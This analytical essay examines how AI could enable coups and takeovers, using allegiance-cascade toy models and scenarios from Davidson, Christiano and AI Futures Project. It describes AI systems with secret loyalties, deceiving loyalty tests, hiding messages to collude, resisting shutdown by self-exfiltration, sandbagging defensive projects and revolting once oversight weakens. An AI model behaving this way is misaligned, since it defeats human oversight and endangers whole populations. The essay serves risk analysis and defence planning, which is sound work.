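A leader could replace human soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that openly obey only him. AI systems could also have secret loyalties, so that officials who relied on them would serve a plotter without knowing it. The head of a leading AI company could arrange this by ordering its systems to build the loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on to theirs. A few people could also gain exclusive access to systems that are better than everyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human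 experts at such tasks.

### Changing what an army expects

Davidson draws on Singh to explain how a small group can win over a whole army. He told AXRP in August 2025 that an unpopular government can be stable because of what soldiers expect of each other. A soldier who disobeys expects his colleagues to arrest him. They would do so even if they also disliked the government, because each expects trouble for not doing his job. Once soldiers think everyone else has accepted a new ruler, the same expectations protect the new ruler instead. This is how the plotter with a tenth of the army wins in Davidson's example.

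Civilians then follow the army. When all the armed forces seem to support the new ruler, officials and companies gain nothing by opposing him and start working out how to fit into the new regime. Davidson adds that the plotters' claims must be believable. People may believe that the senior generals back the coup, but they would not believe that the whole country has always supported it.

AI could make false claims more convincing. *AI-enabled coups* describes a scenario in which most of an army relies on the same AI adviser because it is better than its rivals. Officers planning a coup hack the adviser so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. The plotters then take the main government buildings without serious opposition from the army.

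Private advice would normally be a poor substitute for a broadcast because it does not create common knowledge. But if all officers know that they consult the same adviser, each can infer what the others have just heard.

The toy model of a power struggle shows roughly how many people such an adviser must reach. Suppose the challenger's core holds 0.2 of all power, uncommitted parties hold 0.6 with a threshold spread of 0.1, and everyone who uses the hacked adviser joins the coup. If a tenth of the uncommitted power relies on the adviser, the challenger's chance of winning rises from 20% to 27%. If a third relies on it, the chance rises to 80%, because the people it has fooled make victory likely enough to bring in the rest. Davidson and his co-authors want armies to buy AI from several independent providers. In this example, three equal providers would be too few, because hacking one of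 them would reach a third of the uncommitted power.

Davidson also expects AI to be good at persuasion. He mentions a University of Zurich experiment in which AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum were more persuasive than those of nearly all human users. But changing a stranger's opinion online is much easier than talking an officer into treason, and the forum's users risked nothing by changing their minds.

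Forgery can also backfire on the challenger, because officers who know that AI can imitate a general's voice may ignore genuine announcements, including the challenger's. President Erdoğan's video call in 2016 helped him because viewers believed they were seeing him, and a future president might find it harder to convince them. Physical strength is harder to dismiss, since an officer who sees thousands of drones patrolling the capital can tell who controls the streets even if he doubts the broadcast.

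### When followers become unnecessary

A coup has always needed some cooperation, even from people who take no part in it. Davidson and his co-authors note that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. They succeeded only because the rest of the army let them. Rulers also need civilians to cooperate after a coup. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that a military government in Ghana faced such widespread discontent that it eventually handed power back to a more democratic one. He thinks powerful AI would reduce the need for cooperation by doing the jobs of people who refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the extreme case of a dictator whose automated army and police are completely loyal and suppress any uprising.

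As machines with fixed loyalties replace people, the share of power that can still change sides shrinks. The table shows how this changes the jump in the toy model when the spread of thresholds is 0.1 and everyone starts out expecting the challenger to lose.

| Share of power held by uncommitted people | Core at which success jumps | Chance of winning just before | Chance just after |
|---|---|---|---|
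| 0.6 | 0.31 | 37% | 91% |
| 0.4 | 0.34 | 40% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 44% | 63% |
| 0.2 | no jump | – | – |

The jump disappears once people hold less than about a quarter of all power. If they hold a fifth, the challenger's chance of success still rises steeply in the middle of the curve, by up to five percentage points for each extra point of core power.

Automation can cause a jump before it goes far enough to remove it. Suppose a head of state and his opponents each have a core of 0.2, and everyone expects him to lose if he tries to seize full control. He gradually replaces uncommitted officials and soldiers with machines that obey him, so his core grows as their share shrinks. When he has replaced about a fifth of them, his core reaches 0.33 and his chance of winning jumps from 39% to 80%, because most of the remaining people switch to his side. When he has replaced two thirds of them,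 he has a 60% chance even if everyone who is left opposes him. People switching sides would therefore matter most while automation was only partly complete.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) doubts that authoritarian governments could rely on such machines. It argues that AI agents lack the virtues on which strong states depend, such as honour and sacrifice, and can only simulate loyalty, so they might break the law or undermine the regime. A ruler may not care whether loyalty is sincere if the machines reliably obey. Unpredictable behaviour is the greater danger to him, because he would no longer have human soldiers to fall back on.

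Secretly building a loyal automated army would also be hard. Davidson expects such an army to consist of hundreds of different AI systems controlling different equipment, not copies of one robot soldier. A company that wanted to control all of them would have to hide its influence from military reviewers who were already looking for foreign spies. This would be easier for a head of state, who can openly demand that the army's machines obey its commander-in-chief.

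Automation may also deter human supporters. *AI-enabled coups* warns that a successful ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI. A general who foresees this has less to gain from joining, since his reward may last only until AI can do his job. But if he thinks the coup will succeed without him, he may still join to avoid being on the losing side.

### Soldiers and officials

Davidson and his co-authors say mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The law supports both the loyalty and the expectation. In 1997 the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that a constitution helps people resist a ruler together because it sets limits and everyone can recognise when he crosses them. An obvious breach of those limits counts as public news in the global game.

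But the law often leaves doubt about whether an order is legal, and the person who refuses bears the risk of being wrong. Under the American Manual for Courts-Martial, an order to perform a military duty is presumed lawful, and a soldier disobeys it at his own peril. The presumption does not cover patently illegal orders, such as an order to commit a crime, so a careful challenger would avoid giving them. Davidson and his co-authors suggest that AI could help the challenger find legal justifications.

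The risk of refusing matters most in an executive coup, in which a head of state removes the checks on his own power. Officials can help him just by continuing to do their jobs, whereas soldiers who join a military coup have to abandon their usual commander-in-chief. His opponents have to coordinate to stop him, and anyone who refuses alone may be dismissed or prosecuted. An official may also see no obvious moment to refuse, because each step goes only slightly beyond the last.

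Officials could lose the power to block orders by refusing to carry them out long before AI replaces all of them. Suppose carrying out an unlawful order takes 60% of a ministry's working capacity, so officials can block it if just over 40% of them refuse. If AI systems that always obey do half the ministry's work, more than 80% of the remaining officials have to refuse. Once the systems do 60% of the work, officials cannot stop the order even if all of them refuse.

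The officials would probably give in much sooner. If each official would lose as much from a failed refusal as he would gain from a successful one, the global game implies that refusals succeed only when half of the officials or fewer are needed to block the order. The ministry passes that point when AI does 20% of the work. Below 20%, nearly everyone refuses and the order fails, but above it nearly everyone obeys, although most may still oppose the order. The order's chance of success therefore jumps while it still needs many people's help.

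### Firms

Firms also have legal duties and contracts, but they are more likely than officials to weigh these against profit. A dispute in early 2026 is an example, though it concerned the terms of government contracts, not a coup. Anthropic insisted that the US Department of War should not use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had refused.

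A firm that refuses to supply the challenger while its rivals accept loses the contract and may change nothing, so refusing becomes more worthwhile as more rivals refuse. This may stop being true once all but one supplier have refused, because the last one can charge almost any price. A challenger that needs only one supplier could break a nearly complete boycott with a very large offer.

Dependence on AI services gives the challenger another way to influence firms, if the challenger controls the services. A hospital group or a bank might have to stop working within hours if it lost them. The global game can show how much such a threat matters. As before, b is the gain from joining a successful attempt and k the loss from joining a failed one, but a firm that stays out now loses d immediately, whoever wins in the end. Joining is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least (k − d)/(b +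 k). The strongest incumbent that the attempt can topple then has a strength of

θ* = (b + d)/(b + k)

as long as d is smaller than k. With b = 1 and k = 3, θ* is 0.25 when the firms do not depend on the challenger and 0.5 when losing its services would cost them 1. A purge that imposed the same cost only after a successful attempt would raise θ* to just 0.4. Firms also have more reason to believe the threat to cut off services, because the provider can carry it out before it has won. If a second provider could take over the work quickly, the threat would lose most of its force.

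### A chief executive who never announces a coup

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a takeover in which people have little chance to choose a side. In the story, the chief executive of a leading company fears that the government will push him aside. He has unmonitored access to an AI model that never refuses a request, and asks it to make the company's next systems secretly loyal to him.

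The plan needs access that only certain employees can grant. The chief executive tells a few submissive members of the security and alignment teams that he is secretly investigating insider threats, and they give him the access. Nobody else notices the change. When the government later sets up an oversight committee, its members use an AI that already serves him, and it talks some of them out of grabbing power for themselves.

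The AI then helps persuade the government to merge rival projects into his company. The heads of those projects suspect him and demand tests for hidden loyalties, but the AI passes the tests by deception, and officials dismiss the remaining complaints as envy. By the time the public understands who is in charge, people have gone from joking about his dominance to accepting it. He never needs a military coup, although he could probably carry one out using hidden flaws in the army's weapons.

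Members of the project guess that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, there is a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 40% would need to lower that range to 1.2% to 12%. The range covers only one person acting alone, and the project considers the risk higher if small groups are included.

The scenario depends on four assumptions: developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, outsiders cannot reliably check those goals, one company is far ahead of its rivals, and its chief executive wants power badly enough to take the opportunity. AI Futures Project acknowledges a tension between the first two. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, the chief executive cannot be sure that it serves him.

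A few people still affect the outcome. The plan might have failed if one of the employees had refused to grant access or had told a colleague. But the employees were not following a likely winner, because they did not know that a contest had begun. The chief executive's chances rise most when the AI systems become secretly loyal to him, months before anyone sees signs of it, so he has almost won by the time others rush to his side.

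### Would people follow an AI?

An AI challenger would have trouble making credible promises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as an actor binding itself so that breaking its word is impossible or would hurt it, and calls the commitment credible if others believe the actor will keep it. Once an AI had decisive control, no one could punish it for breaking its promises. If officials think they have only an even chance of being rewarded, the promised reward is worth half as much to them. With a promised gain of 1 and a loss from failure of 3, this lowers θ* from 0.25 to about 0.14.

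*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes a related argument, treating a lasting partnership between humans and AI as a bargain in which each side's position depends partly on what it can do to the other. An official who helps an AI take over may be helping to end the AI's need for what people supply, which the paper examines as a possible source of lasting bargaining power for them. The paper also points out that if AI remains a tool, people are bargaining with whoever controls it, so a human ruler with an automated army could be just as hard to trust.

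AI might eventually be able to make more credible promises than people can. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that AI agents could serve as commitment devices, carrying out agreed actions when certain conditions are met. But officials would have to verify that the agent would do this, and outsiders in the chief executive's story cannot. An AI with money could avoid the problem by paying in advance.

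People who expect an AI to disempower everyone have a strong reason to want it to lose but a much weaker reason to take risks to stop it because, as in Kuran's theory, one clerk or soldier will rarely change the result. If the AI would treat supporters and opponents equally badly, joining it would bring no advantage either, and people might stay at home. A general or a large company has more reason to resist because their choice could decide the struggle.

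*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models how hard it is to unite against a shared threat, though the threat it considers is the automation of people's work rather than a coup. In the model, two movements fight a series of battles, and a movement that has split into several parts fights with only one part at a time. If the AI side is united and has twice the opposition's total strength, the paper's formula implies that a united opposition wins 33% of the time, while an opposition split into ten equal parts wins 5%.

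In this example, uniting is worthwhile for a member only if the sacrifice involved is less than about 28% of what victory would be worth to them. The model also requires every member to agree. People who care little about the future, or think the threat is somebody else's problem, will not make the sacrifice. Park and Tegmark also predict that a movement will unite more easily if its members believe they can win, so an AI could weaken the opposition by convincing people that resistance is pointless.

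### Balancing and bandwagoning

Scholars of international relations have long argued about whether states resist a dangerous power or join it. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), the political scientist Stephen Walt called allying against the threat "balancing" and siding with it "bandwagoning". He studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that balancing was far more common. States reacted to how threatening a power seemed, which depended on its intentions as well as its strength. Walt expected bandwagoning mainly from weak states without available allies and, in wartime, from states that saw one side approaching victory.

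Randall Schweller replied in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that Walt had looked only at states under threat. States also join the stronger side to share the gains. Italy, for example, declared war on France in June 1940, after Germany had nearly defeated the French. The historian Paul Schroeder argued in the same year that threatened states, over several centuries of European history, had tried to stay out of the conflict or had joined the stronger side more often than they had balanced against it.

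The disagreement is partly about which states and which stages of a conflict to count. States that balance against a threat early may find allies, while those that join the likely winner late can already see who is winning. If people responded to an AI in the same way, an openly hostile one would meet the most resistance at the start, when resistance was most likely to succeed, so it would do better to hide its intentions until its victory looked certain. People also differ from states because most officials can resign, whereas a country cannot move away from a dangerous neighbour.

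Researchers can more easily test how people treat a potential ally they believe is an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), groups of three people divided 12 points. Any two could agree on a split and leave out the third. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", although all 2,234 participants were human. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and a randomly chosen round determined each person's bonus.

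In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than players labelled as human. They were part of the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for players labelled as human. When a player labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind and made a deal with only one, the partner was labelled human 63% of the time. Most of the gap in earnings came from worse terms within deals rather than exclusion from them. An AI seeking allies might therefore find plenty, but have to give them a larger share than a human would.

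The penalty was about the same whether participants were told that the AI acted independently or on behalf of a person, so a human plotter represented by AI might face it too. However, the bonuses were small, and participants had no need to fear what their partner might do with the points. Godazgar and colleagues also recruited only people in the United States, and responses to AI vary between countries.

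People who distrust AI could still help one take over without knowing it, because an AI takeover can look like a human coup. Employees who would never knowingly help an AI take over might obey their chief executive, who might himself be wrong about whose plan it was. A firm could also accept a profitable contract without asking what the whole project was for. People might help an AI for an ordinary salary, without expecting the share of the gains that led Schweller's states to join a conqueror.

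### Making refusals visible

Any remedy that keeps people necessary also leaves them the power to change sides. *AI-enabled coups* tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down a domestic uprising. A challenger would then need soldiers, but a cascade among them could still decide the outcome. The rule protects an incumbent best if many of those soldiers are so firmly committed to the law that they count as part of the incumbent's core.

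Clear rules on unlawful orders can help create that commitment. If soldiers know in advance that, for example, no one may use troops to close parliament, they do not have to work out the law during a crisis or guess how their colleagues will interpret it. The same rules could require several officials to approve any large operation by autonomous weapons, as Davidson and his co-authors propose. A plotter would then have to win over several people before displaying overwhelming strength to everyone else.

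People willing to refuse also need to know that they are not alone. During the 2026 dispute, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. It said the government was trying to divide the companies, and added, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the organisers verified signatures but let people sign anonymously. An employee could thus add to a verified count without revealing his name to his employer.

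The letter had limited support. When Axios reported on it, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI had signed. The Google signatories were less than 0.1% of the nearly 200,000 employees at its parent company. In April, more than 560 Google employees signed another letter, which urged the company to refuse all classified military work. According to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*, Google was by then reportedly close to a deal with the department. By contrast, the letter that helped bring back OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 had the support of most of the company's staff by the time it became public.

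Publishing a low count of refusals may discourage people who were waiting to see whether others would refuse. A channel for registering refusals could avoid this by keeping signatures secret until enough people have signed. In 2012 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a similar system, called an information escrow, for allegations of wrongdoing. A trusted third party holds each report and passes it on only if others make matching ones. If officers could register refusals this way, refusing early would carry little risk, because each refusal would stay secret until there were enough to matter.

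Plotters could use the same channel to collect promises of support for a coup, and would benefit from its secrecy just as much. Whoever runs the channel could also forge refusals, suppress them or hand over the names of the people who used it. The operator would therefore have to be independent of the head of state, the senior commanders and the company whose AI systems they use.

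## Would other AI systems join?

AI systems in ministries, armies and companies could also change sides. An early account of AI takeover, *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), depends on many of them doing so at once. Christiano doubted the popular picture of a single malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. He imagined a world that had handed much of its work to AI systems, some of which cared mainly about gaining influence. Training might produce such systems by accident, because a system that wants influence has good reason to do well in training. Developers would struggle to distinguish it from a system that simply wants to do the job.

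At first, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one misbehaves, as when an automated company runs off with its money or a police system starts seizing resources when people try to switch it off. If people deal with small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them. Meanwhile, society comes to depend on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. An influence-seeking system then gains more by securing its place after a collapse than by continuing to please its owners. Christiano expected the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

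The global game also produces a long calm followed by a sudden break. Let θ be the share of AI systems that would have to revolt together before people lost control for good. If a system gains 1 from a successful revolt and loses 3 when a revolt fails and people shut it down, revolts succeed only when θ is below 0.25. Suppose growing dependence on AI lowers θ from 0.6 to 0.3 over ten years. No system revolts in that time. If a war then cuts θ to 0.2, almost all the influence-seeking systems revolt at once, even though their record shows ten years of good behaviour.

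In Christiano's cascade, some systems also simply malfunction because the shock has put them in situations unlike any in their training, and each failure makes conditions stranger for the rest. Like the Afghan soldiers who went home, a power-grid controller that fails this way weakens the incumbent without joining or strengthening the challenger.

### Why rivals might side with each other

The AI systems in Christiano's scenario don't need an agreement to act together, because they all get the same opportunity at once. A deliberate alliance is harder to explain, because AI systems with different goals have no obvious loyalty to each other. For that reason, some people hope to keep them in check by having them supervise one another.

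*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (Ruthenis, 2023) argues that AI systems with different goals would side with each other against people. Very capable systems might reason so similarly that each could predict what the others would do without asking. They might also hide messages in ordinary text or code. They could agree to build a successor that pursued all their goals in fixed proportions. People could join that agreement only if they knew how to write down their own goals precisely enough for the successor to pursue them.

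Ruthenis thinks a more ordinary reason would be enough, namely that powerful parties talk more to each other than to the weak. In his example, two industrial nations that hate each other arrive in a tribe's territory, and the tribe's leader offers to help one of them trap the other. Before that nation's diplomats next meet the leader, they meet their rivals many times. They hint at the offer to win small concessions, the rivals work out what is going on and make a better offer, and the two nations divide the territory between them.

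A commenter objects that real colonial powers fought each other constantly, with local peoples taking one side or another. Ruthenis asks how often the colonised ended up better off for it. The commenter replies that they hadn't claimed this, but that results varied widely. The Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot, for example, and the choice of colonial ally probably mattered. In the conquest of Mexico, local allies decided who won but could not control the winner afterwards, which gives some support to both Ruthenis and the commenter.

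Another commenter doubts that the systems would get the chance to negotiate. Much software handles one request, then forgets it. An AI system used this way might check a hospital patient's treatment plan and, milliseconds later, the safety of a building, with no memory of the patient and no information about who was asking. This would make plotting much harder, but agents that work together for days and keep notes have far more opportunity to do it.

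The number of independent parties also affects whether a plot stays secret. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of exposing it. A plot of 1,000 people would stay secret about once in 23,000 attempts. A plot among five AI models would stay secret 95% of the time if all the copies of each model behaved as one. But a model may have a million copies at work, and if each had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing the plot, secrecy would be about as unlikely as with the 1,000 people. Experiments do find that copies of one model often act alike, but the plot would need them to do so almost without exception.

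### A story of rival systems

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) follows several AI systems through these choices in a story set in 2027. OpenBrain, an American company, is a month ahead of two domestic rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and the Chinese company DeepCent is further behind. OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, secretly has goals of its own, while Elaris's system, Elara-3, has roughly the goals its makers intended.

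The first alliance forms between two AI systems. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its goals and shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent tells its own system, Deep-1, to study the copy. Deep-1 also has hidden goals, and it allies with Agent-4 because each would probably end up powerless if it faced the United States alone. To prevent betrayal, they spread hundreds of thousands of copies of both systems through DeepCent's operations, so that each needs the other.

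Companies and governments choose next. After a whistleblower leaks a memo about Agent-4, NeuroMorph merges into Elaris. The American government makes Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other. Human scientists find the results ambiguous, but the president orders Agent-4 shut down. Most of OpenBrain's computing power goes to Elaris. China freezes its copies of Agent-4 as a precaution but continues to rely on Deep-1, which has improved so much that DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

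Agent-4 then spreads its code across the internet and offers its services to several dozen governments. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. The United States threatens trade restrictions against any country that runs Agent-4, and offers a share of its computing power to countries that admit inspectors. The closest US allies quickly side with Washington, and a number of other countries accept the offer. More than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and begin using Agent-4 for minor tasks. As war begins to seem likely, many countries let Agent-4 choose targets for their drones and missiles.

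In Walt's terms, these governments are balancing against the United States, which they fear more than the AI. They aren't joining a likely winner, since they don't know that a takeover is under way, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their own chance of success at only 10%. Deep-1 makes a similar choice. It helps a system that is about to lose its home, because the strongest power threatens them both. The story therefore illustrates how an AI challenger could find its first allies better than it illustrates an allegiance cascade.

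In December, Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. The United States retaliates against Iran but goes no further, so Agent-4 and Deep-2 do not get the world war they were hoping for. Elara-3 is improving faster than they are, so they offer it a settlement rather than wait. They would leave Earth alone and take three quarters of the rest of the universe, while Elara-3 would look after the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies.

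Elara-3 reports the offer to the White House, which accepts. The three systems design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce the division under cover of a public arms control treaty. China's government and other authoritarian regimes later fall, having learned too late that the systems they relied on had betrayed them.

A 10% chance of taking everything therefore gets the challengers 75% of space. They get such good terms because Elara-3 wants to avoid mass deaths and would rather accept a small share than risk losing everything. A challenger far below the tipping point might still gain a great deal if it could threaten enough damage, and a success curve that counts only outright victory would not show this.

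A scenario can illustrate how a mechanism could work, but it isn't evidence that it would, because the writer decides what everyone does. This scenario's main author says the settlement could equally well have collapsed into war, and that he let it hold largely because that ending was easier to model. Elara-3 turns out to be trustworthy partly because he is more optimistic than his colleagues about giving AI systems the right goals. Kokotajlo, who advised on the story, thinks it moves a little too fast and ends a little too hopefully. He takes the pattern seriously because similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises, but those exercises also depend on what the players find plausible.

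### Betraying the plot

Agent-4 and Deep-1 would each do best to cooperate while that was useful, then betray the other once able to seize power alone. Each can work this out about the other, which gives them reason for distrust. People might exploit that distrust by making a better offer.

In July 2025, Davidson asked why AI systems with hidden goals would plot with each other and never with a group of humans. The question appears in the discussion under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a post about Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's critique of a takeover scenario that Kokotajlo had co-written. A single system that sided with people could expose all the rest. People can also back their promises with laws and courts that they want to preserve, whereas a plotter's promises are less believable because it is already breaking the law and lying. Davidson compares such plotters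 to revolutionaries who turn on each other after they win.

Another participant, GideonF, suggested that if three AI systems overthrew humanity, each might get a third of everything, but one of them might do better by helping people defeat the other two in return for 80%.

The more plotters there are, the smaller the reward needed to get one to inform. Suppose the plot succeeds unless someone informs on it, the winners share everything equally, and each system thinks every other member has a 5% chance of informing. With three members, the plot has a 90% chance of staying secret, and a place in it is worth about 30% of everything. With twenty, the chance of secrecy drops to 38%, and a place is worth less than 2%. A trusted offer of 2% of everything would be enough to tempt any of the twenty, while a member of the three-system plot would want more than 30%.

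Fear of informers can also reinforce itself and cause an allegiance cascade towards the incumbent. If each of the twenty comes to think each of the others has a 10% chance of informing, the plot's chance of staying secret falls to about 14%, and a place in it is worth 0.7%. A smaller reward will then tempt someone to inform, which gives the others more reason to inform first.

Lukas Finnveden, one of Davidson's co-authors on *AI-enabled coups*, supports offering deals to AI systems but doubts that they would reliably prevent a takeover. He thinks people are unlikely to credibly offer a large share of all future resources, even if doing so would save them. This is a serious problem if only three companies have leading systems, but a much smaller one if twenty do. Davidson adds that a few people could pay an informer without everyone's agreement, and that a system with modest wants might accept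 a small reward. Such a system would care more about actually receiving the reward than about its size, so trustworthy courts could matter more than generous terms.

Finnveden argues that the plotters would try to ensure that each still had bargaining power after the takeover, rather than rely on weak promises. He says he would consider a coordinated takeover meaningfully less likely if someone showed that this would be very difficult.

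The AI Futures Project scenario contains two arrangements of this kind. Deep-1 and Agent-4 make themselves depend on each other, which works only while neither can win alone. Later the rival systems build Consensus-1 as an enforcer, but they are not entirely sure it will carry out their agreement.

People could try to give an AI system bargaining power too. Davidson thinks this, together with the law, might put them in a better position than the plotters. Finnveden replies that, without government support, a few individuals could hardly give an AI lasting legal rights or weapons to defend its share. A large sum in bitcoin might be enough for a system with modest goals.

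An informer also has to be believed. Ruthenis, who took part in the same discussion, argues that people could not verify or enforce a bargain with a superintelligence, and that it would rig any tools it gave them to do so. Finnveden expects that once AI systems passed some level of ability, people would be unable to judge which of them was telling the truth about the others. Davidson thinks anyone could understand some evidence, such as a system's attempt to copy itself out of its developer's control. But he concedes that the systems might choose only plots too complicated for an informer to explain, and that superintelligent systems would become good at making useful deals while people might not.

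The argument that some AI systems would inform on others is therefore strongest early on, when people can still check an accusation, protect the system that made it and punish the others. A plot would have to survive this period if it began before AI systems were much more capable than people, but might avoid it by starting later.

### Systems that were never undecided

The argument so far concerns AI systems that would take power for themselves if they could, but many might not want to. Elara-3, for example, never considers joining Agent-4, however good the odds. The commenter who objected to Ruthenis's account of colonialism expects systems like Elara-3 to form a coalition around humanity because they share a partial loyalty to people. The other systems might then form an alliance of convenience against that coalition.

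In the toy model, systems that always uphold the law are part of the incumbent's core. Systems that always obey their users are less dependable, because the user may be the challenger. If the challenger is a general, for example, the general's obedient AI staff would belong to the challenger's core from the start, as would systems with secret loyalties to the challenger. All of these systems are already committed to a side, so it doesn't matter whether they would follow a likely winner.

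Using AI from many companies would help only if some of the systems were trustworthy. Finnveden thinks governments may well want several suppliers for their military AI, but points out that systems with entirely separate histories could all have bad goals. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Abram Demski doubts that even hundreds of companies would produce much variety, because they would train their systems with similar methods and data.

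### Ten per cent loyal, ninety per cent idle

A challenger may not need most AI systems to join it. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, suggested that a coup would be harder if AI systems were as varied as people. Davidson replied with the example of a plot in which 10% of AI systems are secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% are idle. Because the majority would do nothing, the plotters could present everyone with a fait accompli.

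Under the ratio formula with m = 1, a challenger with 10% of all power is certain to win if nobody opposes it. Its chance of winning falls to 53% if a tenth of the remaining power resists (10 against 9), to 18% if half resists, and to 10% if all of it does.

Inaction can also bring a cascade forward. In the toy model of a power struggle, everyone who had not joined the challenger fought for the incumbent. Suppose instead that they stand aside until they join. If i is the incumbent's core, the challenger's chance of winning becomes

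p = (c + u F(p)) / (c + u F(p) + i)

The table compares the two assumptions. The uncommitted systems again hold 60% of all power, and everyone initially expects the challenger to lose. In the last two columns, the systems join once victory looks likely enough, with thresholds centred on 50% and a spread of 0.1. They never join in the two columns before those.

| Challenger's core, c | Always resist | Always stand aside | Resist, then join a likely winner | Stand aside, then join a likely winner |
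|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 13% | 5% | 13% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 25% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.12 | 12% | 30% | 12% | 72% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 75% | 32% | 90% |
| 0.32 | 32% | 80% | 92% | 92% |

If the other AI systems never join, the chance of success rises linearly with the size of the challenger's core, and it rises two and a half times as steeply when they stand aside as when they resist. If they do join a likely winner, the chance of success jumps at a core of about 0.31 when they resist by default, and at only 0.11 when they stand aside. With everyone else idle, a challenger with a core of 0.12 has a 30% chance against an incumbent with 0.28, which is enough to attract the systems with the lowest thresholds, and the rest then follow.

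Whether inaction by AI systems helps or hinders a challenger depends on what the challenger needs. A head of state who gives unlawful orders needs AI systems to keep working, but a group that has already seized the capital may need only to be left alone. Training AI systems to stop and refuse when they are unsure would therefore obstruct the head of state but help the group.

AI systems could also help a challenger by leaving useful work undone. Kokotajlo argues, in the discussion under his post, that a company's AI could sponsor many impressive projects to protect society yet neglect the few that would stop a takeover. Employees might disagree about whether this was suspicious, just as people now disagree about what it reveals when an AI company neglects governance reforms. Davidson suggests asking human experts and the AI separately for the fifty most promising defences. If the AI missed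 an excellent idea that the experts found, this would be some evidence that it was holding back. He doubts that a company racing its competitors would bother to run this test.

Making AI systems resist suspected coups by default is also dangerous, because a system acting on its own judgement might mistake a lawful emergency order for an unlawful one or fall for forged evidence. If thousands of copies made the same mistake, they could bring down the government they were supposed to protect. A more cautious rule would have them refuse orders from anyone whose authority was in doubt, preserve the evidence and alert several officials and judges named in advance. This would add little force to the incumbent's side, but people willing to resist could learn of a coup in time to act.
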